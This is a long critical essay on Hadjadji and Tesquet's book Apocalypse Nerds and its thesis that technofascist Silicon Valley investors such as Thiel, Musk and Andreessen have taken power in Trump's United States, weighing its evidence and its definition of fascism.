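# Apocalypse Nerds by Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet: the argument that technofascists have taken power in the United States

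## The book, its authors and its sources

*Apocalypse Nerds: Comment les technofascistes ont pris le pouvoir* ("How the Technofascists Took Power") is a political essay in French by two journalists, Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet. Éditions Divergences published it in September 2025, according to Trench Tech (2025), a French podcast on technology and ethics that recorded the authors that same month. Hadjadji and Tesquet argue that part of Silicon Valley's elite has built an anti-democratic ideology out of libertarian and counter-revolutionary ideas. They say this elite has gained state power with Donald Trump's second administration and is using that power to empty the democratic state from within.

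The public backdrop to the book is Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. In *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, the political theorist Jonathan Durand Folco (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Elon Musk among those present. Ugo Palheta, who interviewed Hadjadji and Tesquet for Spectre's *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?*, sees the ceremony as a sign that these owners had acquired a new political role. Newspapers were using the word "techno-fascism" within days, so Hadjadji and Tesquet did not coin it, but they tried to define it. Café-Librairie Michèle Firk, the Montreuil bookshop that hosted them that October, thanks them in its notice *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025) for theorising a term that people often invoke and rarely define. They use it to mean the meeting of an authoritarian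 libertarianism with a fascist-leaning exercise of power.

### The authors

Hadjadji writes on the political economy of digital technology. Her first book, *No Crypto* (2023), also published by Divergences, attacks the cryptocurrency industry, and much of *Apocalypse Nerds* seems to start from it. Paul Haupterl summarises each of the six chapters of *No Crypto* in *Au cœur de l'envoûtement capitaliste*. In the second, Hadjadji traces the ideological origins of cryptocurrency to the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted encryption to protect people from state surveillance and who drifted towards libertarian circles from the late 1980s. Julian Assange and the future investor Marc Andreessen were both on their mailing list, which began in 1992. In the last chapter, she asks why Peter Thiel, Steve Bannon and the French far-right politician Éric Zemmour all took an interest in crypto, and answers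 that its intellectual roots were reactionary to begin with.

Haupterl accepts much of this but criticizes Hadjadji for relying on journalism and a circle of crypto critics, and for making little use of researchers who had observed holders of the currencies firsthand. He thinks their work might have softened her conclusions.

Tesquet works on the investigations desk of *Télérama*, a French cultural weekly, and has written for years about surveillance technology. That helps explain why the pair so often talk about Palantir when they discuss their book. Palantir sells data-analysis software to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies.

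### The title

Thiel published "A time for truth and reconciliation" in the *Financial Times* on 10 January 2025, ten days before the inauguration. The authors took their title from this article, as they explain in an interview with Jean-Louis Missika and Henri Verdier in *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026). Thiel used "apocalypse" in its Greek sense of a revelation, where most readers would think of a final catastrophe. On their reading, he wants to supply the instruments of that revelation himself, and they note that Palantir is named after a seeing stone in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. They also interpret Thiel as meaning that the revelation would open the way to an alternative, anti-democratic order.

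The title also refers to Francis Ford Coppola's film *Apocalypse Now*. Hadjadji mentioned this when the interviewers asked about the American bombing of Caracas and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, because the pictures reminded her of the film. She also uses the phrase "horsemen of the apocalypse" for a group of entrepreneurs, financiers and ideologues who, she says, want to impose post-democratic regimes.

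The book's most original sense of "apocalypse" applies to venture capital. If apocalypse is the stretch between time and its end, Hadjadji and Tesquet say, then venture capital is an apocalyptic business. The investor funds a hundred ideas and expects ninety-nine to fail, while the last may bring enormous wealth and perhaps, in the investor's own mind, save humanity. If everything fails, the investor can still retreat to a bunker in New Zealand.

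The interview gives two different answers on how seriously to take the religious language. In one passage, the language expresses a real dread, in which the end of the world that these men announce tends to merge with their own end. In another, which the speaker calls "more Marxist", the talk of Antichrists and revelation distracts from a plain strategy of financial conquest.

### The people in the argument

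Thiel is the central figure. He co-founded Palantir and reads European philosophy, above all René Girard and the German jurist Carl Schmitt, for whom politics begins with naming an enemy. Hadjadji and Tesquet present him as the link between the ideas, the money and the politicians. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, was long seen as the Democrat of the two, but he now supports Trump's harder immigration policy. Hadjadji and Tesquet call him just "a second bad cop".

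Trump gave Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns the social network X, an improvised department for cutting back the federal government. Hadjadji and Tesquet also cite Musk's support for the German far-right party AfD as an example of worsening a democracy's existing troubles until it collapses. Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which they use as an example of how this milieu puts ideas together.

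The writer most important to the argument is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began blogging in 2007 as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin wants a king-like chief executive to run the state as a company. Hadjadji and Tesquet credit him with the idea of channelling Trump's "monarchical energy" into something lasting. Nick Land, a British philosopher, resigned from the University of Warwick in 1998 and moved to Shanghai. According to Durand Folco, Land extended Yarvin's ideas in the essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), and its title has become a name for the whole school. Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur, proposed in *The Network State* (2022) that online communities should acquire land and seek recognition as countries. Hadjadji and Tesquet take their picture of where the project leads from this proposal.

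Two of the figures hold office. Hadjadji and Tesquet describe JD Vance, the vice-president, as the link between the technology elite and Trump's popular base, and as a political creation of Thiel, who largely financed his winning Senate campaign in 2022. Durand Folco adds that Vance acknowledged Yarvin's influence in a 2024 interview. David Sacks, a South African-born investor close to Musk, became Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, and is the clearest example of one of these investors entering government.

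The book's thesis is easier to defend if it covers fewer people. Missika objected that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley and that the other executives came over to Trump out of pragmatism. Hadjadji and Tesquet replied that Trump's own national-conservative allies make much the same distinction, since they count Thiel and Sacks as committed but suspect Bezos and Zuckerberg of paying for goodwill. The Montreuil bookshop was less careful, and put Sam Altman of OpenAI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the same "sinister gallery" as Yarvin. *La sommation technologique* (Regnauld, 2026) cites the book but warns that the technology industry is not one ideological bloc.

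### The order of the argument

The steps below follow the authors' own accounts in interviews, and need not match the book's chapters.

Hadjadji and Tesquet begin by challenging the image of Silicon Valley as a progressive place. That image persisted because of Google's closeness to the Obama administration, the way employees around San Francisco vote, and years of Republican complaints about censorship by left-wing platforms. None of this reveals much about the owners' politics. So they go back to an older reactionary strain in the region, from Stanford University founder Leland Stanford's sympathy for eugenics to the cypherpunks of Hadjadji's first book.

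American libertarians were politically weak, and from the 1980s some of them found allies on the hard right of the Republican Party. Hadjadji and Tesquet link their ideas to a much older European tradition, that of thinkers who opposed the French Revolution, such as Joseph de Maistre. They think these ideas crossed the Atlantic, changed, and are now coming back to Europe as an American import.

The book only then turns to the second Trump administration, presenting it as the moment when this body of thought meets an executive willing to act. The authors describe the coalition around Trump as a set of rival factions that share enemies more than principles. They then discuss the state and how private firms and private territories might take over its functions. Next they cover Europe, including French admirers of the American model such as the politician Sarah Knafo and the businessman Pierre-Édouard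 Stérin. The notes to the Trench Tech episode follow a similar order: portraits of the ideologues, then the mechanisms inside the state with examples from migration policy and surveillance, then the spread to Europe.

Verdier regretted that the book's call to action, which discusses local solidarity and empathy, fills only the final two pages.

### What the authors work from

AUBP, a Geneva bathing association that invited the pair to speak, describes the book in *Philo aux Bains* (2025) as a mix of journalistic investigation and philosophical reflection. Its sources are mostly public. The people it covers do not publish in academic journals and tend to despise universities (Thiel pays students $100,000 to drop out and found companies), so the authors draw on their blogs, podcasts, newsletters and online manifestos.

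Verdier reminded Hadjadji and Tesquet that they had once suggested reading these men's investment portfolios as political manifestos. They agreed, for Thiel more than anyone. They include both companies and politicians in his portfolio because they believe he never separates the two. They complain that the press dwells on his seminars about the Antichrist and pays less attention to his recent investment in uranium enrichment, which they connect to the energy that artificial intelligence will need.

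Hadjadji and Tesquet openly draw on earlier scholarship. Hadjadji says they are far from the first to do this work, and names Sylvie Laurent's *La Contre-révolution californienne* (2025). According to Readzis' summary of that book, Laurent traces the tech industry to Ronald Reagan's California and its restoration of hierarchies, and denies that it came out of the counterculture. Hadjadji and Tesquet take the idea of an "anti-Enlightenment" tradition from the historian Zeev Sternhell, and their model of a regime made of competing factions from Franz Neumann's study of Nazi Germany. The Montreuil bookshop also saw the influence of Quinn Slobodian, a historian of capitalists who want to escape the nation-state.

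This kind of evidence reliably shows what people wrote and what they paid for. Yarvin's posts show what he argued and when, and the millions Thiel spent backing Vance can't be dismissed as rhetoric. Together they strongly support the first half of the thesis, that an anti-democratic current exists among technology investors and has money. The exact wording of quotations matters, though. Missika quoted Thiel as having written that democracy is the enemy of freedom. In the milder sentence that Durand Folco cites, from a 2009 essay, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Thiel's remark that the CIA is a subsidiary of Palantir is also hard to interpret. He made it on Reddit, in answer to a user who had asked whether Palantir belonged to the CIA. Hadjadji and Tesquet take it as a conviction about companies and states, but it could just as well have been a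 joke.

The second half of the thesis is about power, and texts and investments are much weaker evidence for it because they can't show on their own what caused a policy. The American National Security Strategy of late 2025, for example, treats Europe's liberal democracies as an ideological adversary. Hadjadji and Tesquet call it the written form of a speech that Vance gave in Munich that February. That is plausible, but it would show only that Vance's views became policy, not that Thiel or Yarvin put them there. Hadjadji and Tesquet also offer a more prosaic explanation, that Washington was reacting to European regulation of platforms such as X, and Missika had another, that small states are easier to dominate than a union of 450 million people. The document fits all three explanations, and choosing between them would require drafts of the strategy or testimony from the officials who wrote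 it.

The problem gets worse where several groups wanted the same thing. In 2022 Yarvin published a plan for replacing American democracy with total executive authority. Project 2025, the programme that the conservative Heritage Foundation drew up for Trump's return, came from Christian nationalists and traditional conservatives, but Durand Folco finds most of Yarvin's points in it. If that's right, a policy that matches Yarvin's plan is poor evidence that anyone in the White House was following it. Durand Folco, who shares much of Hadjadji and Tesquet's outlook, says his own study is interpretive and not based on fieldwork or empirical inquiry.

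Two of Hadjadji and Tesquet's views also limit what they can conclude from their sources. They hold that these men care nothing for doctrinal consistency, and point to the people Andreessen thanks in his manifesto, who include an Italian futurist, Ayn Rand, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol. They also say that ideology often hides commercial interest. Both views may well be true, but if so, a manifesto is a poor guide to what its author will do in Washington, and the argument has to rest mostly on evidence about money. That evidence is ambiguous too, because an investor with no politics who merely expected data centres to need a great deal of electricity might also have bought into uranium enrichment.

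## What the authors mean by technofascism

Tesquet defines technofascism as a meeting of authoritarian libertarianism with fascist-leaning power. Hadjadji defines it as the way modern technology and its tools reshape historical fascism and drive a counter-revolution against democratic deliberation and the nation-state. Hadjadji's definition therefore gives the tools themselves a part in the political change, while the prefix "techno-" in Tesquet's only identifies who holds the libertarian ideas.

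Tesquet bases his version on a history in four steps: Silicon Valley's reactionary strand, the libertarians' move to the hard right, Yarvin and Thiel's borrowing from European counter-revolutionaries, and Trump's second administration.

### The reactionary strand

Hadjadji says that reactionary thinkers and the technology industry have always been close and sometimes allied. She relies partly on Sylvie Laurent's *La Contre-révolution californienne* and cites George Gilder, an American writer who championed entrepreneurs and the computer age. In her blunt summary, Gilder wanted women in the kitchen having children so that great entrepreneurs could lead the digital revolution.

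Hadjadji also returns to the early cryptography activists of her first book. People took them for anarchists because they were relaxed about drugs and hostile to authority, but they read Ayn Rand and the Austrian economists and wanted markets to organise society. She dates them to the late 1960s, and the printed interview calls them "cyberpunks". This confuses the cypherpunks with the Californian counterculture, which came a generation earlier.

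Other French writers had already made this point. In *Au-delà de l'idéologie de la Silicon Valley* (2024), Cellard, Heuguet and colleagues objected that the familiar story of hippies, hackers and libertarian students who converted to capitalism leaves out venture capital and the openly reactionary views of some investors. The first step of the argument is therefore fairly well supported, as long as the claim is modest. Gilder and the cypherpunks show that such ideas were around in Silicon Valley for decades, but not how many people held them.

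### Libertarians and the hard right

Ordinary libertarians want the state out of both the economy and private life. Hadjadji gives the examples of prostitution, guns and drugs, which they would leave to the individual. Paleolibertarians also want a free market but are socially conservative, and Tesquet adds that their conservatism is hierarchical and segregationist.

Tesquet says these libertarians found allies in the paleoconservatives on the Republican right. Durand Folco describes the paleoconservatives as nationalists who favour traditional values, tariffs and staying out of foreign wars. Tesquet says the new current also left the Washington think tanks for the South, where it gathered around the Mises Institute in Alabama.

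Tesquet's main example is Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German-born economist often described as Yarvin's mentor. Hoppe certainly belongs to this milieu. Most chapters of his *Democracy—The God That Failed* (2001) began as talks at conferences of the Mises Institute and the Center for Libertarian Studies, and he names Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard as his greatest influences. The book's introduction reads like a lament for Habsburg Austria. Hoppe argues that if the United States had stayed out of the First World War, the war would probably have ended in a compromise, the monarchies would have survived, and the Bolsheviks, the Fascists and the Nazis would have found it almost impossible to seize power.

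Hoppe bases his case for kings on ownership. In *A Critique of Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Thesis*, Sierpiński (2016) describes Hoppe's argument that a monarch owns the government and grows richer when his subjects do, so he exploits them less, borrows more carefully and is less willing to spend money on wars. In Hoppe's view, an elected leader is only a temporary clerk and has no such stake.

Tesquet overstates Hoppe's position when he says that Hoppe pleads for a return to monarchy. According to the library summary of Hoppe's book, he considers monarchy a lesser evil than democracy. He prefers a "natural order" to both, in which private owners and insurers would replace the state.

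Tesquet also paraphrases the most notorious passage in Hoppe's book as saying that a libertarian society must physically exclude people with "alternative lifestyles", including welfare recipients, environmentalists, communists and homosexuals. The original passage, on page 218 and reproduced by the Laissez-Faire Institute, is milder in some ways. Hoppe is discussing a covenant, a private community founded to protect family and kin, and he would remove people who habitually promote other ways of life. He mentions "parasitism" but not welfare recipients. However, he also writes that there can be "no tolerance toward democrats and communists in a libertarian social order". Tesquet leaves out the democrats, though their exclusion is the best evidence for his argument. A critic in the Daily Friend, a South African publication, objected that Hoppe's supposedly libertarian order would expel people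 for advocating democracy.

The passage also shows how a form of libertarianism can be authoritarian. In Hoppe's version, property owners would expel people by contract, without needing a government.

Tesquet's next argument is weaker. He says paleolibertarianism became the centre of gravity of American libertarianism and so, "almost mechanically", of the technology elite, which was already libertarian. But a movement's centre can shift without every member shifting too. Some technology investors may have stayed with the older kind of libertarianism, and the only way to find out is to look at each one.

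### Thiel's sentence

Thiel's key text is *The Education of a Libertarian*, an essay he wrote in April 2009 for Cato Unbound, the online journal of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. It contains the famous sentence "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." The response to the financial crisis had convinced him that governments would answer too much debt with more debt and more government. Capitalism, he wrote, "simply is not that popular with the crowd". He added that the growth in welfare recipients since 1920 and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron, because libertarians found both groups hard to win over.

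In 2009 Thiel wanted "an escape from politics in all its forms" and suggested looking for it in cyberspace, in outer space and in floating settlements at sea. In cyberspace, PayPal had set out to create a currency free of government control. He didn't expect much from outer space before the second half of the century, but he called settlements at sea a realistic risk. He saw a "deadly race" between politics and technology, and thought a single person building the right machinery might decide the outcome.

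Readers reacted most strongly to the remark about women. On 1 May 2009 Thiel replied in Cato Unbound's *Your Suffrage Isn't in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* that it was absurd to suggest that women would lose the vote, or that taking it away would solve anything. He thought no class of people should be disenfranchised, though he had "little hope that voting will make things better". He thought the rights under attack were those of people imprisoned over mild drugs, tortured by the American government or made to bail out banks. He also complained that politics makes people see the world as "us versus them".

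The Thiel of this essay differs from the one in Tesquet's genealogy. He published it with Cato rather than the Mises Institute, and he took the ordinary libertarian position on drugs. His complaint about "us versus them" is hard to reconcile with enthusiasm for Carl Schmitt, unless he thought Schmitt described politics correctly and wanted to escape it. Hadjadji and Tesquet say he cites only Europeans, but the essay's few references include the American science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. His doubts about voting weren't unusual. That same month, a libertarian blogger at Econlib (2009) wrote that the only good thing about voting was that it let people throw out incumbents peacefully.

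The essay shows that Thiel thought majority rule conflicted with his kind of freedom, and that he chose that freedom. This is anti-democratic in a fairly plain sense, but he hadn't yet shown any wish to govern anyone.

Thiel later changed course. Chait (2016), in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, contrasted Thiel's 2009 interest in private islands and space colonies with his speech at the Republican convention and the more than one million dollars he had given to help elect Trump. Chait's title contains both halves of Tesquet's definition, nine years before *Apocalypse Nerds*. In a December 2021 interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel said that calling himself a libertarian had partly been a "cowardly" way to admit that he would always lose and to be left alone. He said that supporting Trump had been much more dangerous in Silicon Valley than supporting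 Ron Paul, which was acceptable.

Even then, Thiel continued to use democracy as a standard. In Grabien's transcribed clip *Peter Thiel*, he agrees with Musk that if Trump could not beat "the machine" in 2024, it would always win and America would no longer have a democracy. *Apocalypse Nerds* can fairly say that Thiel gave up on escaping the state and began backing candidates to run it, but his public statements don't form a settled doctrine of authoritarian rule.

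### The European inheritance

Verdier asked Hadjadji and Tesquet whether a tradition had really been passed down from Joseph de Maistre over two centuries, or whether they made the connection because it was intellectually beautiful. Tesquet answered that Yarvin openly claims the inheritance, and that people in Budapest, Washington and Paris now share references that include Maistre and Edmund Burke. He also pointed to the "great replacement", the French writer Renaud Camus's theory that immigrants are replacing native Europeans, which some American intellectuals now admire. Tesquet said that Yarvin meets only Camus and Éric Zemmour when he visits Paris.

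Schmitt matters more to the argument, because he supplies a theory of what a state is for. Tesquet stresses that Schmitt replaced liberal deliberation and compromise with the sovereign's decision. Hadjadji takes from Schmitt the formula of a strong state and a healthy economy. In her view, the technofascists would keep the army and the police, partly automate and privatise them, and end redistribution.

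This is good evidence that people in these circles read and quote the counter-revolutionaries, but weaker evidence of an unbroken tradition, since a programmer who already disliked democracy could have gone looking for distinguished predecessors. The authors' argument requires only that Yarvin and Thiel hold these ideas now, whether or not the tradition is unbroken, and their case is stronger for Yarvin.

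### Why "fascism"

The first three steps concern reactionary thought. Maistre, who died in 1821, was not a fascist, and Hoppe counts fascism among the disasters that followed the fall of the monarchies. The fourth step introduces fascism. Tesquet says the executive increasingly adopts practices and imagery from historical fascism, though he concedes that nobody in the administration claims to be a fascist or a Nazi.

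Hadjadji argues that fascism is a process as well as a regime, and that circumstances can restart this process in hybrid forms. Tesquet looks for "invariants", features that persist as the ideas around them change. These include ways of using power, the naming of enemies, a break with democratic modernity, and palingenesis, or rebirth. He finds palingenesis both in transhumanists, who want to overcome the limits of the body, and in the most reactionary part of the religious right. Hadjadji hears it in Trump's promise to restore America. She also says that opposition to Trump's enemies, from immigrants to Greta Thunberg and Barack Obama, unites the coalition.

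Defining fascism broadly, as a process, lets the word cover more things. Hadjadji describes "carbofascism" as a second present-day mutation of fascism. It is the drive to extract all the oil and gas and speed up growth whatever the harm to workers and living things, while trusting technology to solve the problems later. Carbofascism seems to differ from technofascism in its target, which is the natural world rather than democratic institutions. Yet her description includes no dictatorship, violence or national rebirth, and many democratic governments have had similar energy policies.

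Hadjadji also answers the complaint that the word "fascism" belongs to historians of the twentieth century. She thinks the French treat fascism as frozen in its own period and reserved for historians. Tesquet agrees that this would make fascism an inert object, though he thinks arguments about the term are healthy. The philosopher Alberto Toscano, in Contretemps' *Contre le fascisme tardif*, also defends using the word for the present.

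The reply works against anyone who would forbid the comparison, but the talk of credentials is irrelevant to a historian who accepts that fascism might return and still thinks this isn't it. Nicolas Lebourg, a historian of the far right, told Alvarez (2026) in *Les illibéraux utilisent la démocratie pour déconstruire l'État de droit* that he prefers "illiberals" for movements that use democracy to dismantle the rule of law. Regnauld sees the present as a return of "reactionary modernism", the historian Jeffrey Herf's name for the mixture of hatred of reason and worship of technology that fed into Nazism. Citéphilo's *Cyberpunk. le nouveau système totalitaire*, a notice for a talk by the essayist Asma Mhalla, leaves open whether events have already moved on to a stage after technofascism.

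### The label against the historians' definitions

Griffin defines fascism as a populist ultranationalism built around a myth of rebirth, but Tesquet uses only the myth of rebirth. Griffin means the rebirth of the nation, whereas a transhumanist who hopes to upload his mind is thinking of himself, or at most of the species. Hadjadji and Tesquet acknowledge this difference when discussing the people who want to found new countries. They coin the word *Grokgemeinschaft*, after Musk's chatbot Grok and the Nazis' *Volksgemeinschaft*, or people's community, for a society that selects its members for technical performance rather than nationality. A movement that wants to make nations obsolete fits poorly with the ultranationalism in Griffin's definition.

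Robert Paxton's definition of fascism in *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004) is stricter. Under it, people obsessed with their community's decline or victimhood turn to cults of unity, energy and purity. A mass party of committed nationalist militants, working uneasily with traditional elites, abandons democratic liberties and uses violence without legal or moral restraint to cleanse the nation and expand abroad.

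Some of these features are present in the coalition around Trump, where talk of decline is everywhere and wealthy elites are certainly collaborating. Hadjadji and Tesquet would add expansion, citing the capture of Maduro and the threat to annex Greenland. Other features are in dispute. Durand Folco compares the masked agents of the immigration agency ICE to Mussolini's Blackshirts, but the Blackshirts began as a party militia and ICE is a state agency. The comparison gives reason to worry about the state, but it doesn't show that the coalition has a mass party of militants.

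Mass mobilisation is the hardest feature to assess. Trump has a large popular following, and some of his supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021. Durand Folco notes that Yarvin's plan for a takeover also ends with supporters in the streets, because Yarvin thinks such a revolution can't succeed without them. But Durand Folco also quotes a description of Musk's cost-cutting department as a coup carried out office by office, with no crowds and no martial law. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that in the Bible a unanimous crowd is always wrong, and that a 99.9% vote is a sign of being in North Korea, views that are hard to reconcile with a cult of unity.

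On their own, the technology owners lack the nationalism and the mass following, and Trump's movement comes closer to having both. Paxton compared fascist regimes to two-part glue, an image Regnauld uses to open his book. Fascist dynamism and conservative order are the resin and hardener, bonded by a common hatred of liberalism. Tesquet's "meeting" has much the same structure. But in Paxton's scheme, the rich men who join the fascists are the conservative elite, not fascists themselves. On that reading, "technofascism" might describe the alliance, if Trump's movement is fascist. But the book's subtitle depends on applying "technofascists" to men like Thiel and Andreessen, and that would be the wrong name for them.

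### Does the prefix add anything?

Grégory Chatonsky, an artist who writes about digital technology, criticizes the term on different grounds. In *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme / From Technofascism to Vectofascism*, which doesn't mention *Apocalypse Nerds*, he argues that the word treats technology as a mere instrument of a fascism that existed before it. In his view, this makes the prefix decorative and preserves the comforting idea that bad people have hijacked neutral machines.

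Chatonsky proposes the term "vectofascism" instead, after the vectors, or long lists of numbers, in which machine-learning systems represent words, images and users. Fascist crowds gathered in a square, where everyone saw the same giant portrait. Each user of X now sees a different feed, but an algorithm can still synchronise people who never meet. Chatonsky therefore considers it nostalgic to speak of "masses", and argues that even the crowd at the Capitol formed online first. If he is right, the lack of marching columns doesn't count against the argument of Apocalypse Nerds. But it also removes one of the main reasons for calling anything fascist, although he keeps "fascism" in his own term.

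Parts of Chatonsky's argument are weak. He says the term implies that technology is neutral, but also that it inherits Heidegger's view that modern technology is harmful in essence, and these two views are hard to combine. He reads Thiel's 2009 sentence as a mathematical relation, with freedom as the quantity to maximise and democracy as a constraint to remove. But Thiel was arguing that voters don't like capitalism, which takes no mathematics. Chatonsky also says the ideas of Yarvin and Land emerge from the properties of these vector spaces, but Hoppe had made much of the case against democracy by 2001 using only Austrian economics.

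Regnauld is more convincing when he complains that critics have called everything technofascist, from nuclear power stations to TikTok. French opponents of nuclear power were already denouncing "electro-fascism" in the 1970s, he recalls. In *Lettres simiesques*, the technology critics of Pièces et main d'œuvre applied "technofascism" to the cybernetic steering of society and to eugenics. Hadjadji and Tesquet at least tie the word to particular owners and their political allies.

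Chatonsky's main objection applies to Tesquet's short definition, which would be the same if the authoritarian libertarians had made their money in oil. The objection is weaker against Hadjadji's definition, and weaker still against Tesquet's account of Palantir, a company he calls "a theory of the state". He thinks its founders see the company as a model of what the state should become, largely automated and no longer slowed by deliberation. Palantir's software identifies targets and ranks threats, much as Schmitt's sovereign names the enemy. If this account is right, the politics is built into the software's design, and nobody could take it over and use it for the opposite purpose without rebuilding it.

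This answers Chatonsky better than anything in the definitions. But Tesquet offers it as a growing conviction about what the founders imagine, and the step from ranking to sovereignty is large. Software that ranks people applies criteria that somebody chose. If immigration officials chose the criteria, the officials named the enemy and Palantir is a powerful contractor, which is close to the instrument Chatonsky complains about. To support his claim, Tesquet would need cases in which the software led an agency to pursue people its officials would otherwise have left alone.

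## The claim that technofascists have taken power

Hadjadji and Tesquet mean at least four things when they say technofascists have taken power: technology investors hold office and pay for campaigns; they and their allies are hollowing out the state from within; private firms do work the state used to do; and some investors want their own territories to compete with states. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each could be true without the others. For example, a donor can get a friend elected without weakening the government, and a company town in Texas can exist under any president.

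### Offices and money

The evidence is strongest for Thiel's link to Vance. Hadjadji and Tesquet report that Thiel spent several million dollars backing Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Vance spent two years in the Senate and then became vice-president. Thiel's money helps explain that rise, but it doesn't show that he directs Vance now, since a sitting vice-president needs a rich backer far less than a first-time candidate does.

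Sacks had more direct power as Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, accuses Sacks, who had large investments in both fields, of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. But the job did not stay with investors. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, ran AI policy for eight months of his second term, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", Duster reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Neither Wiles nor Clayton came from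 venture capital, though the policy may still suit the industry, since Clayton wants America to keep its lead in superintelligence.

Hadjadji and Tesquet also say that hundreds of millions of dollars from the technology industry, especially from crypto companies, decided Trump's re-election. They don't separate money for Trump's own campaign from money for congressional candidates, and only the first could have helped him directly.

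The midterm elections of November 2026 are a useful check on Hadjadji and Tesquet's remark that money buys power in the United States. Musk spent $474 million, by a *New York Times* count of disclosures up to mid-October cited in *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). The headline figure in *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) is slightly lower. About $200 million went to support Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, who lost (Barrow, 2026, *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand*). Musk said afterwards that he felt "pretty foolish", though he added that the result might have been worse without him. Technology investors' money bought them access to a president who had won, but it did not keep his party in control of Congress.

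### Emptying the state

Hadjadji and Tesquet think that opponents of a modern state don't need to overthrow it, because they can weaken it from inside until its structures collapse. The best-known plan for doing this is RAGE, short for "Retire All Government Employees", which Yarvin proposed in 2012. Durand Folco interprets it as a plan to purge opponents and replace them with loyalists rather than dismiss everyone.

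Yarvin's 2022 plan for a "butterfly revolution" has seven steps. The candidate campaigns openly on autocracy, purges the bureaucracy, ignores the courts, co-opts Congress, centralises the police, closes universities and established media, and finally brings his supporters into the streets. Trump would be chairman of the board and pick an experienced executive to run the country, whom he could fire for poor results. Yarvin wanted this new authority to have roughly the powers that the Allied occupiers had in Germany and Japan in 1945.

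Durand Folco sees the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as the start of this purge. Musk ran it from January to May 2025 and aimed to cut hundreds of billions of dollars. His team used AI to look for savings and gave the General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing, its own chatbot. This closely resembles Yarvin's plan, in which the president also brings in a businessman to run things. But Yarvin's chief executive was supposed to replace the whole system of government, and Congress and the courts were still in place when Musk left.

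DOGE's later standing is less clear. The menu on the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) page still listed "Reform Government (DOGE)" among the administration's top priorities in the autumn of 2026, but that doesn't show that the office still had staff or a budget. In June 2025, days after Musk left government, he and Trump fell out in public. Trump threatened his government contracts and Musk talked of founding a rival party, but they later made up. A photograph in Neal (2026), *Musk’s Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed*, shows Trump giving him the National Medal of Science on 8 October 2026. By then Musk mattered more as a donor and ally than as an official.

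"Emptying" also describes only part of what happened to the government. According to Durand Folco, the 2025 budget law set aside $170 billion for the immigration agency ICE, detention centres and deportations. This is consistent with Hadjadji's claim that technofascists would keep the police and the army while ending redistribution. But spending on this scale strengthens the state where citizens have most to fear from it, and an ordinary authoritarian president might want the same thing without being influenced by libertarian theory.

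### Palantir, Starlink and the state's work

Palantir's founders started the company after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they believed American intelligence had failed and a private firm could fill the gap. Tesquet believes its real ambition is to "devour" the core functions of the state. He says it could do this by making the state depend on it. A police force keeps its own data, but Palantir owns the method for making sense of it. If the two fall out, as Palantir and the New York police did, the company can withdraw its method and leave the police with data they can't use.

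His main current example is ICE. He says the state has largely privatised this armed wing and handed the choice of targets, and even operational decisions, to software. *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem* (Hilden, 2026) reports that the administration paid Palantir $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, which is less than 0.02% of the $170 billion. Even a program this cheap could decide whom agents arrest. But the agents who make the arrests work for the government, so "largely privatised" is an exaggeration if Palantir supplies only the analysis.

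Palantir was close to DOGE too. Hilden notes that some of its employees left to work there, and the company itself helped the department, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords*. These ties show that Palantir has influence inside the government, but not that it stands above it. Tesquet infers the latter from Thiel's remark on Reddit that the CIA is Palantir's subsidiary. But Tesquet himself points out that the remark alludes to In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, which helped finance Palantir at the beginning, and this makes it more likely that Thiel was joking.

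Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, may be a better example than Palantir. SpaceX restricted the service in Ukraine during Russian air attacks in October and November 2026, according to *Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026). Two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, wrote to Musk demanding that he preserve all records about the restriction. If Musk made the decision alone, a private owner was exercising a power over war that people normally associate with governments, but if the administration asked for it, he was carrying out its foreign policy. The records would help establish which of these happened.

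### Private countries

Hadjadji and Tesquet regard the current enthusiasm for strong nations as a transitional stage. In their account, libertarian investors want to break up federations such as the European Union into single states, then make those states compete with private providers of law and security. They also think the capture of Maduro and the threat to Greenland offered these investors land and minerals for data centres and "free cities".

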